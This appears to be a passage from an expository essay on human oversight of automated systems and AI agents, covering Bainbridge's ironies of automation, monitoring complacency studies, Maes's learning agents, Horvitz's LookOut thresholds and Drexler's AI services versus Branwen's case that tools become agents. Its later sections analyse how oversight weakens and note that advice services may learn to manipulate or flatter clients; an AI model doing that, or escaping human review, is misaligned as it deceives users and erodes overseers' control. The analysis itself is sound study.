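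A designer who automates a plant because he considers its operators unreliable makes mistakes too, and he leaves the operators whatever he could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge called the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have provided little support for them. The operators must watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, but after months of watching he may overshoot and have to correct himself repeatedly, as a beginner does. He also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported some concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on skills that operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation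 would never learn them.

The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly does not have that time.

Bainbridge took Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments to show that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Automatic alarms can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

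Even an attentive operator may not be able to tell whether an automatic system is working properly. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, for example, the controller keeps the temperature normal by opening the valve a little further each day. The operator sees the temperature change only after the valve is fully open, when the controller can no longer correct it.

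Bainbridge's paper is short and combines other people's studies with reasoning about how operators work. She did not measure how often these difficulties caused accidents. She wrote that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish the data because the figures were hard to interpret. The comparison of experienced and inexperienced operators supports her account of manual skill well. Her half-hour figure alone does not justify the claim that it is humanly impossible to watch for rare faults, since an operator can glance at a display from time to time instead of staring at it.

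### Watching an automatic system while busy

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on how well people notice the failures of an automatic system, in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment in more detail.

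In that experiment, 24 adults kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to maintain the right levels, while an automatic system watched four gauges. The gauges developed 16 faults every 10 minutes. The system corrected most of them, and the participants had to catch the rest within 10 seconds. The experimenters told them to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but warned them that the automatic system was not completely reliable.

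For half of the participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, with the system catching 14 of the 16 faults in every 10-minute block for some and 9 for the others. For the rest, its reliability alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the system off without warning to simulate a complete failure.

| | Constant reliability | Alternating reliability |
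|---|---|---|
| First 10 minutes | No significant difference between the groups | No significant difference between the groups |
| Later blocks with automation | Detection stayed low | Detection rose above 80 per cent after the fourth block |
| Last 20 minutes, automation off | Detection improved but remained worse than in the other group | Detection remained better |

The two groups had caught faults about equally well when they did the whole job by hand, and the group that later caught more did not neglect the flying or fuel tasks to watch the gauges. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh attributed the difference to complacency. People who had seen the system behave the same way for about 20 minutes stopped checking it properly.

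Consistent performance seems to have made people less watchful, even when it was consistently poor. People whose system missed 7 of every 16 faults did no better than those whose system missed only 2, though the first group had less reason to stop checking and attend to something else.

Participants caught the failures very efficiently when the gauges were their only task, and reliability made no difference. They missed faults when they had other work to do. The boredom that worried Bainbridge does not explain the missed faults, at least in sessions of this length. Fan-out also gives operators other work, because they are meant to use the time one robot leaves free to direct the others.

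The experiment has obvious limits. Two missed faults every 10 minutes is far more than a pilot or plant operator would normally see, and a participant who missed one put nobody in danger. The 1992 report suggested that complacency could still be a problem with automation that was at least 99 per cent reliable, but the experiment did not test this. Even so, it gave some support to the psychologists who distrusted human monitors in 1951.

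### What designers tried

Bainbridge suggested that where stopping a plant is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down to give people time to think. A failure that develops within seconds requires an automatic response, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators could run the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. She also wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

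Bainbridge thought that if people must check a computer's individual decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow. This would preserve supervision but sacrifice some of the efficiency that was the reason for automating.

Simulators help only with failures that somebody has thought of. For unforeseen failures, Bainbridge recommended practising general strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on them to think for themselves when the procedures did not fit. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her argument to training, procedures and design in general, and describe how these remedies can worsen the problems they were meant to reduce.

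Other researchers tried to vary the division of work from minute to minute, which they called adaptive automation. In a 1979 study that Bainbridge describes, Chu and Rouse had a computer take over some decisions whenever an operator fell behind. The computer took over when one other task was waiting if the operator was steering by hand, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was steering. Operators left to divide the work themselves do not always do it this way. Bainbridge quotes an earlier report that operators let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

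Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues also tested a simple form of adaptive automation. In 10-minute blocks, participants did three tasks by hand, then let the computer do one of them, and then did all three by hand again. Automating one task improved tracking and gauge-watching, though the benefit shrank with practice. Performance did not get worse when participants returned to manual control, but 10 minutes is too short to lose a skill. Participants noticed only a quarter to a half of the small deviations the experimenters had built into the automated tasks.

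*Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) describes later work on adaptive automation, including methods of classifying the operator's state so that the system could adjust to it. That classification is another automatic judgment that may be wrong. The complacency experiment suggests a simpler remedy, letting the system's reliability vary so that people keep checking it. Bainbridge had already warned against deliberately adding failures, because operators would stop trusting the system.

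### The cost of being ready

Fan-out includes the time a person spends instructing machines, but not the time needed to stay capable of taking over from them. An operator with 31 robots, each needing 2 minutes an hour, has a full schedule. If one robot fails in an unforeseen way and the operator needs 15 minutes to understand what happened, seven others will run out of instructions in that time.

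The operator also has to practise manual control. Running each of the 31 robots by hand for 15 minutes would take 465 of the 480 minutes in an eight-hour shift. If the robots were all alike, he could practise on just one, which would take about 3 per cent of the shift. But he wouldn't learn from that what another robot had been doing for the past hour.

Better automation lets machines run longer unattended, which raises fan-out but gives the operator fewer chances to learn how they behave. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, might need the greatest investment in training. A company that bases staffing on fan-out alone would expect to spend less on operators as its machines improve, and could overlook this need for training.

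Bainbridge expected automated systems to still need some people, because she thought that automating some parts of a process would always cost more than it was worth and that the public would not accept dangerous systems with nobody in charge. An operator kept mainly to reassure the public can do that without being able to run the plant, so the company has less reason to pay for him to practice.

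## Software agents of the 1990s and when a program should ask

By the early 1990s, many people without a plant operator's training used computers for mail, news and meetings. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory thought they had too many tasks to direct each one themselves. She proposed software agents, programs that would learn a person's habits and take over some of the work, as a new secretary does.

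In her best-known paper on the subject, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), Maes objected that the dominant style of interaction, direct manipulation, "requires the user to initiate all tasks explicitly and to monitor all events." Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for systems with quick, reversible actions and immediate results. Shneiderman thought people needed more direct manipulation, and he and Maes debated the question at two conferences in 1997.

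### A program that learns habits

Some earlier designers had expected users to write rules for their own agents, and others had tried to build in all the necessary knowledge themselves. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) thought the first approach required too much of the user and the second too much of the engineer. They built a mail agent and a calendar agent that started with little knowledge and learned by recording what the user did.

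Each time the user files a message, the mail clerk stores a description of the message (its sender, its recipients, words in the subject line and so on) together with the action. When a new message arrives, the program finds the most similar stored cases, perhaps five of them, and predicts the action they best support. It also calculates its confidence in that prediction:

confidence = (1 − (A ÷ a) ÷ (B ÷ b)) × share of the compared cases that are close enough to count

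A is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and a is the number of close cases with that action. B and b are the same measures for cases with a different action. Suppose all five cases are close, and the predicted action is filing the message under "travel". Four cases have that action, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and the fifth, at 0.8, has the action of deleting. Confidence is then 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.94. If only three cases are close, two for filing (the nearest at 0.4) and one for deleting (at 0.5), confidence falls to (1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5) × 3/5 = 0.36.

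The user sets two thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the program suggests an action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and keeps a record the user can inspect. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, it would file the first message and suggest what to do with the second. Maes and Kozierok pointed out that a user could raise the "do-it" threshold for actions that are hard to reverse.

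The program gets most of its direction from the user's ordinary work. The user can also correct it or train it with made-up examples, and *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes on the 1994 paper, adds that it can take advice from other people's agents. Over time the program should take on more tasks, though only repetitive ones. When a situation resembles few stored cases, the program's confidence is low and it leaves the decision to the user. But it measures resemblance only by the features its designers chose, so it would treat an invitation to a regular Monday meeting as familiar even if the user had just resigned.

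Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. The agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, and they assigned low confidence to almost all of the wrong ones. However, the users were simulated, and trials with real people had only just begun. Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning.

### The debate of 1997

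*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their debates. Maes argued that computers had changed since the invention of direct manipulation. Twenty years earlier, a file stayed where its owner had put it, but Web pages appeared, moved and vanished without any action by the user, who couldn't point at something he didn't know existed. Letizia, a program from her laboratory, looked ahead from the page a user was reading and recommended links that matched his earlier browsing. Another, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could have an agent try to sell a U2 album for $12, accept no less than $9 and keep the price high until near the end of two months.

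The student using Kasbah gives his agent a goal and a criterion, and the agent only bargains within them. Letizia's user gives it no instructions, so the program has to infer his interests from what he reads and can get them wrong, as an OLIVER could.

Maes accepted that agents would make mistakes. In a 1995 remark, also in Elon University's collection, she said that people give up some accuracy whenever they delegate, whether to a human or a program. She therefore worked on uses where mistakes did little harm, since a poor recommendation for a Web page wastes only a few seconds. Her best argument against relying on better displays was that people don't want to do some work, however easy it becomes. She said she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface.

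Shneiderman's best example of direct manipulation was a display of 4,700 young offenders' records, which plotted each offender's age against the number of days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many decisions had taken longer. The plot also showed odd lines, which the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found drug arrests from one county on one day, which officials had dealt with together. Nobody had thought to look for this, and Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in a tenth of a second.

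That argument is weaker now that AI systems can often find patterns nobody told them to look for. Shneiderman's argument about responsibility has held up better. He wanted people to be able to predict what a system would do, so that they would feel in control and take responsibility for their decisions. He disliked the words "intelligent" and "autonomous" because they encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents but didn't see why agents raised a special problem. Inferred goals do seem to raise one. A student who set a minimum of $9 has agreed to sell at $9, but a man whose mail agent buries an urgent message because of his past habits never agreed to a specific rule like that.

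During the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was using it to photograph the event, and almost all of his pictures were unusable because the camera focused on whatever was in a small central area, usually the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman held himself responsible for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for not showing the user where the camera was focusing.

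By 1997, Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer together. In her 1995 article *Intelligent Software*, Maes had expected agents to appear on the screen as "living" entities with animated faces, but in 1997 she said that the most successful agents were practically invisible. She called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to understand and bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He accepted that software could adapt below the surface, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, as long as the pedal still did what the driver expected.

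Maes proposed adding an agent to FilmFinder, a program from Shneiderman's laboratory that showed films as dots arranged by year and popularity. The agent could highlight the parts of the display most likely to interest the user, who would still choose the film. Shneiderman still wanted automation to work behind controls that the user operated, whereas Maes also wanted programs to offer help or act without being asked.

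### LookOut

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wanted to combine the two approaches, starting from the program's uncertainty about what the user wants. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) lists twelve principles for designs in which either the person or the program may take the next step. He advised designers to automate only where the user gains something over doing the job by hand, and to make the service easy to start and stop. He also wrote that an uncertain program should do less but do it correctly, and consider whether a question is worth the interruption.

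Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, which worked with Microsoft's mail and calendar program, Outlook. When the user opened an e-mail, LookOut estimated the probability that he would want to schedule something or see his calendar. It had learned this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it continued to learn from what the user did. If it acted, it searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for him to correct. If it could not identify a day, it might show the whole week. LookOut could also ask before acting. In one mode, it asked through a talking animated character, which made an apologetic gesture and disappeared if the user was too busy to answer.

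In effect, LookOut used expected utility to choose a level of automation for each e-mail. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Horvitz explained the method with graphs but no numbers, so the values in this example are illustrative.

| What LookOut does | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1 | 0.2 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.7 |
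| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If the user wants an appointment and LookOut does nothing, he can still open the calendar himself, so the outcome is worth 0.4. An unwanted calendar window covers what he is reading and is worth only 0.2. An unnecessary question is less of a nuisance. If p is the probability that he wants to schedule, the expected utilities are:

act: 1 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

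ask: 0.8 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p

do nothing: 0.4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

Asking and doing nothing are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = 1 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Acting and asking are equally good when 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.71, and act above 0.71. At p = 0.6, for example, asking is worth 0.76, acting 0.68 and doing nothing 0.64.

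These thresholds serve the same purpose as Maes and Kozierok's "tell-me" and "do-it" settings, but they are calculated from how good or bad each outcome would be. LookOut came with default values for the outcomes, and users could change those values or set the thresholds directly.

The thresholds depend on accurate probabilities. Suppose LookOut gives a probability of 0.75 to a group of messages, but users want to schedule something for only 60 per cent of them. It will act on all of them and average 0.68, whereas asking would have averaged 0.76. Horvitz explained how such a program can choose, but he did not report how often LookOut guessed correctly or whether it saved anyone time.

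### The price of a question

A question disrupts a user more when he is busy. If this lowers the value of asking by the same amount whether or not he wants an appointment, the range of probabilities in which LookOut should ask narrows at both ends.

| Extra cost of a question | Do nothing below | Ask | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.64 |
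| 0.10 | 0.57 | Never | 0.57 |

If the value of asking a question falls by 0.10, LookOut asks no questions but takes more actions the user didn't request. When the probability that the user wants the calendar is 0.6, LookOut opens it without asking and is wrong four times in ten, which may serve a busy user poorly. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. If the value of asking falls by 0.05 and the value of an unwanted action falls from 0.2 to 0.1, LookOut should ask when the probability is between 0.50 and 0.69. Being in a hurry can lower the threshold for acting, because the user loses more if the program fails to help.

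Better timing can make a question less disruptive. Horvitz recorded how long several users looked at a message before turning to the calendar. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

Asking is most useful when a mistake would be serious. If LookOut could accept invitations on the user's behalf, an unwanted acceptance might have a utility of −5 on the same scale. Acting would have an expected utility of −5 + 6p, and the program should ask until p reaches about 0.97.

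All these calculations assume that a program may infer a person's goal when he hasn't stated it, and that the demand on his attention should be weighed against the benefit of a correct answer. This differs considerably from Licklider's symbiosis, in which frequent exchanges with the computer helped people find out what they wanted. If LookOut asks whether to schedule a meeting, the question could also help the user realize that he would rather not attend. A designer could assign a higher value to asking to account for this, but he would have to estimate how often it happens.

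The program can also weigh only the goals its designers provided for. LookOut distinguished messages that called for scheduling from those that did not. A message cancelling a meeting also contains a date and time, so LookOut might well offer to schedule the meeting. The user would then have to notice the mistake.

### The Office Assistant

Microsoft had already given a very large number of people a helper of this kind, the Office Assistant, which came with the Office 97 programs. This animated character, best known as a paper clip with eyes, grew out of Lumiere, a research project that began in 1993. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes how the researchers studied experts who tried to work out from users' behaviour what help the users needed. The researchers then built models that revised the probability of each possible need as the user worked.

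In one demonstration with the spreadsheet program Excel, the user searched through several menus, selected the whole sheet and paused. The prototype, which differed from the product Microsoft shipped, offered help in a small window that didn't interrupt his typing and disappeared with a brief apology if he ignored it. The window had a "volume control" slider for requesting more or fewer interruptions.

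| | Lumiere prototype | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the user's needs | Patterns of actions over time, combined with the words of any query | A few recent actions, analysed separately from words |
| Knowledge of the user's skill | A lasting profile | None |
| When it used the probability models | Continuously | When the user asked for help |
| What triggered unrequested help | A probability above a threshold the user had set | Simple rules |

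Horvitz writes that he and his colleagues worried when they heard about the rules, because they expected the tips to distract people. The Assistant became notorious for doing so. *Making Agents Less Annoying*, a paper from outside Microsoft, contrasts the Assistant with a person, who would not turn somersaults for half a minute before leaving when you decline their help. It also describes the prototype's volume control as ironic, given what followed. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001 and removed it from Office 2007.

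The figures from the LookOut example suggest why unrequested tips could become so irritating. If users want only one tip in ten, doing nothing is worth 0.94 and asking is worth 0.71, so even a polite offer makes things worse on average. A program that follows a fixed rule for interrupting, without estimating whether the user wants help, can make this mistake repeatedly.

The Assistant is weak evidence that programs should not guess what users want, although people often cite it as proof. Its unrequested tips did not depend on the probability models. It also doesn't show that Lumiere's approach would have succeeded. Horvitz was judging a departure from his own design, and Microsoft did not release the full version for comparison. The volume control would also have helped only users who noticed it and moved it.

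### High automation and high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman argued that designers had wrongly treated human control and automation as opposite ends of one scale, as in Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. He treated them as separate dimensions and wanted designers to aim for a high degree of both. One of his examples was the phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically and compensates for shaking hands, while the person sees the picture on the screen, composes it and decides when to take it.

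The claim is convincing for cameras, partly because the person and the machine decide different things. But the camera may still focus somewhere the photographer doesn't want, and he keeps control only if he can see its choice and change it. On a phone this takes a glance and a tap. A mail agent that files 200 messages overnight doesn't let its user check its choices beforehand. He can read its report in the morning, but at five seconds a message that takes about 17 minutes, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

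## Drexler's AI services and the objection that agents would win

A mail agent's work is quicker to check than that of a program whose research few people can follow and whose reports come faster than anyone can read them. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, took up this problem at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could keep directing AI systems that outperformed them at every task, provided the systems took the form of services.

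Drexler's report grew out of documents he had shared since December 2016 with people who worried about AI safety. Many of them pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues one goal across the whole world and keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had explored the dangers of such a machine in *Superintelligence* (2014). Drexler objected that the picture came from an idealized model of a human decision maker and had little to do with how developers made AI systems.

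### Services that make services

An AI service uses limited resources and time to perform a task for someone, regardless of which system or systems do the work. Drexler's main example is translation. A good translator of chemistry textbooks has to know chemistry, and a good translator of novels has to understand human motives. An ideal translator might therefore know more about the world than any person does, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

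Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is Drexler's name for a collection of services that grows until it covers every task people want done, including developing new services. He argues that if AI can eventually automate all human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can eventually automate AI research. No program has to rewrite itself, because stable systems can build and test other stable systems, as engineers do with their tools now.

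Suppose a warehouse manager wants help with restocking and no suitable program exists. A development service asks what he wants, suggests some designs and checks anything unclear with him. It assembles a system from existing parts, such as a forecaster and a program that compares suppliers, and tests it on last year's sales. Once the system is running, the service uses his complaints to improve it. The manager writes no formulas and chooses no algorithms. Drexler expected human roles to shift "from technical implementation to general task description and performance evaluation". This would continue the shift that Gorry and Scott Morton observed in 1971 and take it much further.

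Drexler thought the shift would be gradual. Programs could already search for better neural network designs in 2019, but people had to define what the search should cover. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but didn't estimate how long.

### "No compelling value"

Drexler used the term "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) for a single self-directed system able to do anything. People gave two reasons for thinking such agents were almost unavoidable. A program that could improve AI might turn itself into one, or one might be so useful that somebody was bound to build it.

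Drexler answered the first reason by arguing that automated research improves the technology as a whole, and nobody has to gather the improvements into one system. He answered the second by pointing out that customers want a car driven, a patient cared for or a theorem proved, and none of these services requires every ability at once. If a development service can supply each one on demand, AGI agents "offer no compelling value".

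Drexler also thought services would be easier to check. Developers can test a finished product before they release it, and they can have several independent systems propose solutions and others look for faults. If one component predicts human preferences, they can examine it separately, without wondering whether a larger agent has a reason to deceive them.

Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Drexler intended the "comprehensive" in CAIS to mean the same as the "general" in AGI, so no agent could offer anything beyond comprehensive services. But a company choosing between one agent and forty coordinated services would still have to find out which is cheaper, faster and less likely to fail. Drexler argued that putting every function into one agent would merely hide the complexity. That is a reasonable engineering expectation, but nobody had built either kind of system, so he could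 not compare their costs.

Drexler thought somebody would build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people wanted to "realize the dream of AGI", and that good development services would make it easier. He hoped that by then people would have other powerful services to help keep such agents under control.

### Three human roles

If AI research speeds up, competitors may be tempted to remove the people who slow it down. Drexler replied that this depends on which of three roles those people play.

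| Role | What the person does | Effect on the research |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Carries out steps within the process | May hold it up |
| Guidance | Sets objectives and assesses results, for example by seeing how well new components work in applications | Steers it from outside |
| Monitoring | Watches the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, in order to intervene if something looks unsafe | Can stop it from outside |

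Developers can gain speed by dropping participation while keeping the other two roles. Drexler concluded that even very fast progress in basic AI technology "need not sacrifice safety".

He gave no figures, but an invented example shows the tradeoff between speed and frequent correction. Suppose a system takes one day to design an experiment, run it and evaluate the result, and so completes 365 research cycles a year. A person who takes part in every cycle and adds two days to each reduces the total to about 121. A person who reviews the results from outside once a week doesn't slow the system, but it runs seven cycles between corrections.

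So Drexler is right that oversight need not delay the research, but weekly review corrects mistakes late. The participant can stop a mistake before the next experiment builds on it, while the weekly reviewer may find that six more experiments already have. If a mistake only wastes time, weekly review is usually still better. Suppose one cycle in ten goes wrong and spoils every later cycle until somebody corrects it. The participant then gets about 109 good cycles a year and the weekly reviewer about 245. The reviewer stays ahead until more than four cycles in ten go wrong.

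These figures assume that the reviewer catches every mistake. If judging a cycle properly takes the two days that the participant spent on it, the reviewer can judge only three of the seven cycles in a week. For the rest he has to rely on a summary, probably written by another AI service, and people who watch a reliable automatic system tend to stop checking it. Faster research makes the problem worse, because 168 cycles pass between reviews if each takes an hour. A participant who still needed two days for each cycle would cut the yearly total from 8,760 to about 179, so his employer would have a much stronger reason to remove him.

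Counting cycles is also the wrong way to compare the two arrangements if a mistake does irreversible harm. By Wiener's condition, a weekly review is safe only if no such harm can occur within the week. Drexler accordingly restricted his argument to basic research on algorithms, training methods and development tools, whose results need not affect anyone until somebody builds an application with them. He left out applications that act on the world, many of which he expected to need extensive human involvement. The argument therefore depends on the research staying isolated from the outside world, because an experimental system with an internet connection could do damage long before anyone turned it into a product.

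### When a service should ask

For applications, Drexler proposed using AI to make it easier for people to give directions. He assumed that advanced systems would overcome the language barrier that had worried Licklider, and that people could describe a task and criticize the result in ordinary words. Even imperfect understanding would be useful, because a system could ask what someone meant. Developers would also limit each task's purpose, resources and allowed side effects. Self-driving car software, for example, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets.

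No request mentions everything the person cares about, so Drexler wanted to fill the gaps with models that predict human approval and disapproval. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. Developers could train a model on news, novels, court records, advice columns and sitcoms, and invite the public to find cases where its predictions were wrong.

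Such a model predicts how people would react to an event, not whether the event will happen. If a restocking service plans to double the price of paper for hospitals during a shortage, the model can predict that people will be outraged, but not that the new supplier is about to go bankrupt. Drexler accepted that approval models would miss unpredictable consequences. He thought the criteria might be fairly straightforward for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

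A service would also use the models to help decide when to ask for advice, based on whether people are likely to care about a matter and how confidently the service can predict what they would approve of.

| | Confident about approval | Unsure about approval |
|---|---|---|
| People probably don't care | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| People probably care | Follow the prediction | Ask |

Unlike Horvitz, Drexler gave no method for working out the value of asking a question, but his approach would remove many pointless questions. A restocking service might not know whether the manager prefers white or brown cartons and still not ask him, because hardly anyone minds which color they get.

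A service with many users could also apply one user's answer to the rest. Suppose 10,000 warehouses use the same service, and 500 new questions that deserve a person's attention come up each month. If one manager's answer to each question is used for every warehouse, each manager answers one question every 20 months on average. But a manager who would rather lose money than turn away a customer may give answers the others don't want, and a bad answer would spread to every warehouse. Drexler recognized that approval models would have to allow for differences between people.

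A service that follows this rule asks only about matters it expects people to care about. If it fails to foresee that a cheap supplier will close, it has no reason to ask about that risk. To address this, Drexler proposed having other AI systems criticize plans before anyone acted on them and monitor the results afterwards. Machines would then do much of the checking for unforeseen problems, and would involve people when they found one.

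### Oversight as part of the product

Drexler argued that human oversight is "a source of value" in design work, because it is how clients get what they want. People who expect competition to eliminate oversight are treating it as a burden. In the service he sketched, the client describes an idea in words, drawings and gestures. The system turns it into a specification, generates designs, simulates and scores them, and shows the client the better ones. The client mostly responds to proposals, unlike Engelbart's architect, who had to specify the thickness of every wall. A firm that stopped consulting clients would finish sooner, but its clients would not get the buildings they wanted.

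Drexler applied the same reasoning to medical research. Critics had imagined telling a superintelligent agent to cure cancer, with nothing in the goal to rule out kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler would divide the work among services that design experiments, run them and analyse the data. People would oversee funding, experiments on living subjects and treatment, as laws and institutions usually require anyway.

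Oversight of this kind gives people what they ask for, which may be bad for them. Drexler mentioned news that spreads whether or not it is true, and food that stimulates the appetite regardless of its effect on health.

Clients also need advice that isn't designed to win them over. Suppose an advisory service can recommend either of two suppliers. The first would save the warehouse $10,000, but the manager has never heard of it and there is only a 50 per cent chance he would accept it. The second would save $6,000, and there is a 95 per cent chance he would accept it. If the service's developers score it on the savings that result, recommending the first supplier is worth $5,000 on average and recommending the second is worth $5,700. The service therefore scores higher by recommending the worse supplier, or by exaggerating the merits of the better one.

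Drexler proposed scoring advice by the result that would follow if the client accepted it. The first supplier then wins by $10,000 to $6,000, and salesmanship adds nothing to the score. This removes one incentive to manipulate the client, but developers still have a commercial one, because a company selling honest advice may lose business if customers prefer advisers that flatter them. Drexler expected that competition would often favour manipulation unless something counteracted it.

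### Tactics for machines, strategy for people

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a machine to advise a person first. Drexler called these tactical, and he expected militaries to let machines guide missiles and traders to let them make fast trades, because anyone who waited for a person to decide would lose. Strategic decisions take longer, have higher stakes and often lack a clear criterion. Drexler saw little reason for people to give up control of these: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options."

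After the mill fire, for instance, a service might offer three options. The warehouse can buy more expensive paper now for an extra $20,000 and fill every order, buy some of it for $8,000 and leave 200 orders unfilled, or wait for the mill to reopen, which costs nothing extra but leaves 900 unfilled. The service drops a fourth plan that would cost $9,000 and leave 300 unfilled, because the second option is better on both counts. The manager chooses among the three, so the service doesn't need to estimate how much he minds disappointing his customers.

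Drexler pointed out that a strategy chosen slowly can allow a fast response. The United States has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and the plans provide for an overwhelming counterattack at short notice. He thought events would rarely require an entirely new strategy at superhuman speed. In an emergency, a leader could still scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice".

A leader who picks by gut from a machine's excellent list of options may well do fine, but nearly all of the choice's quality comes from the list. The leader can't choose an option that the machine left out, and has no time to ask why it is missing. Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy that nobody chose. For example, a program that picks the cheapest supplier for each of 20 orders a year may leave a warehouse with one mill as its only supplier.

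Licklider had kept people in charge of goals because machines were not yet ready to set them. Drexler assumed that machines could outperform people even at planning, but he expected senior decision makers to keep strategic control because they would want to, and because ceding more of it would add risk for diminishing benefits. He didn't need to set an end date for human control, since these reasons would still apply as machines improved, provided the people in charge could keep their positions.

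### Why tools might become agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. It compares possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised), Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The first is speed. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, no improvement in the machine can make the process more than twice as fast.

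Suppose the person and the machine each need an hour. Removing the person halves the time. If a better machine needs only six minutes, the two together take 66 minutes, and removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast. So the faster the machine gets, the greater the speedup from removing the person. Branwen thought this might justify replacing people even with an AI that was worse in other respects. He added that users want to arrive without having to drive, and don't want advice about the route for its own sake.

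His best historical example was advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players let programs suggest moves and chose among them. From about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. The role Drexler reserved for strategists, choosing among a machine's suggestions, was only a stage in this history. But chess players agree on what counts as winning. The manager choosing between higher costs and unfilled orders has no such agreed standard, so a better program can't make his preference unnecessary in the same way.

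Branwen acknowledged that laws and the fear of disasters might slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

His second reason was that agents learn better, because they can choose their own data and experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. A program that always tests the middle of the remaining range can find it to within a degree in 10 tests. One that has to learn from tests at random temperatures would need about a thousand. Branwen described how AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level and led it to positions that had never come up in human games.

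He also offered a simple proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do whatever a tool does by only answering questions, and it can also act when that helps. He noted that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

The argument about learning threatens human direction less than the argument about speed does. Branwen counted choices such as which part of an image to examine or which examples to study next as actions. A program can make both choices without taking any decision that its user would have wanted to make. Drexler's research services could also choose their own experiments on a computer while people guided them from outside. The threat is greater when the experiment is a medical trial or a change in prices, because learning faster then requires acting on people.

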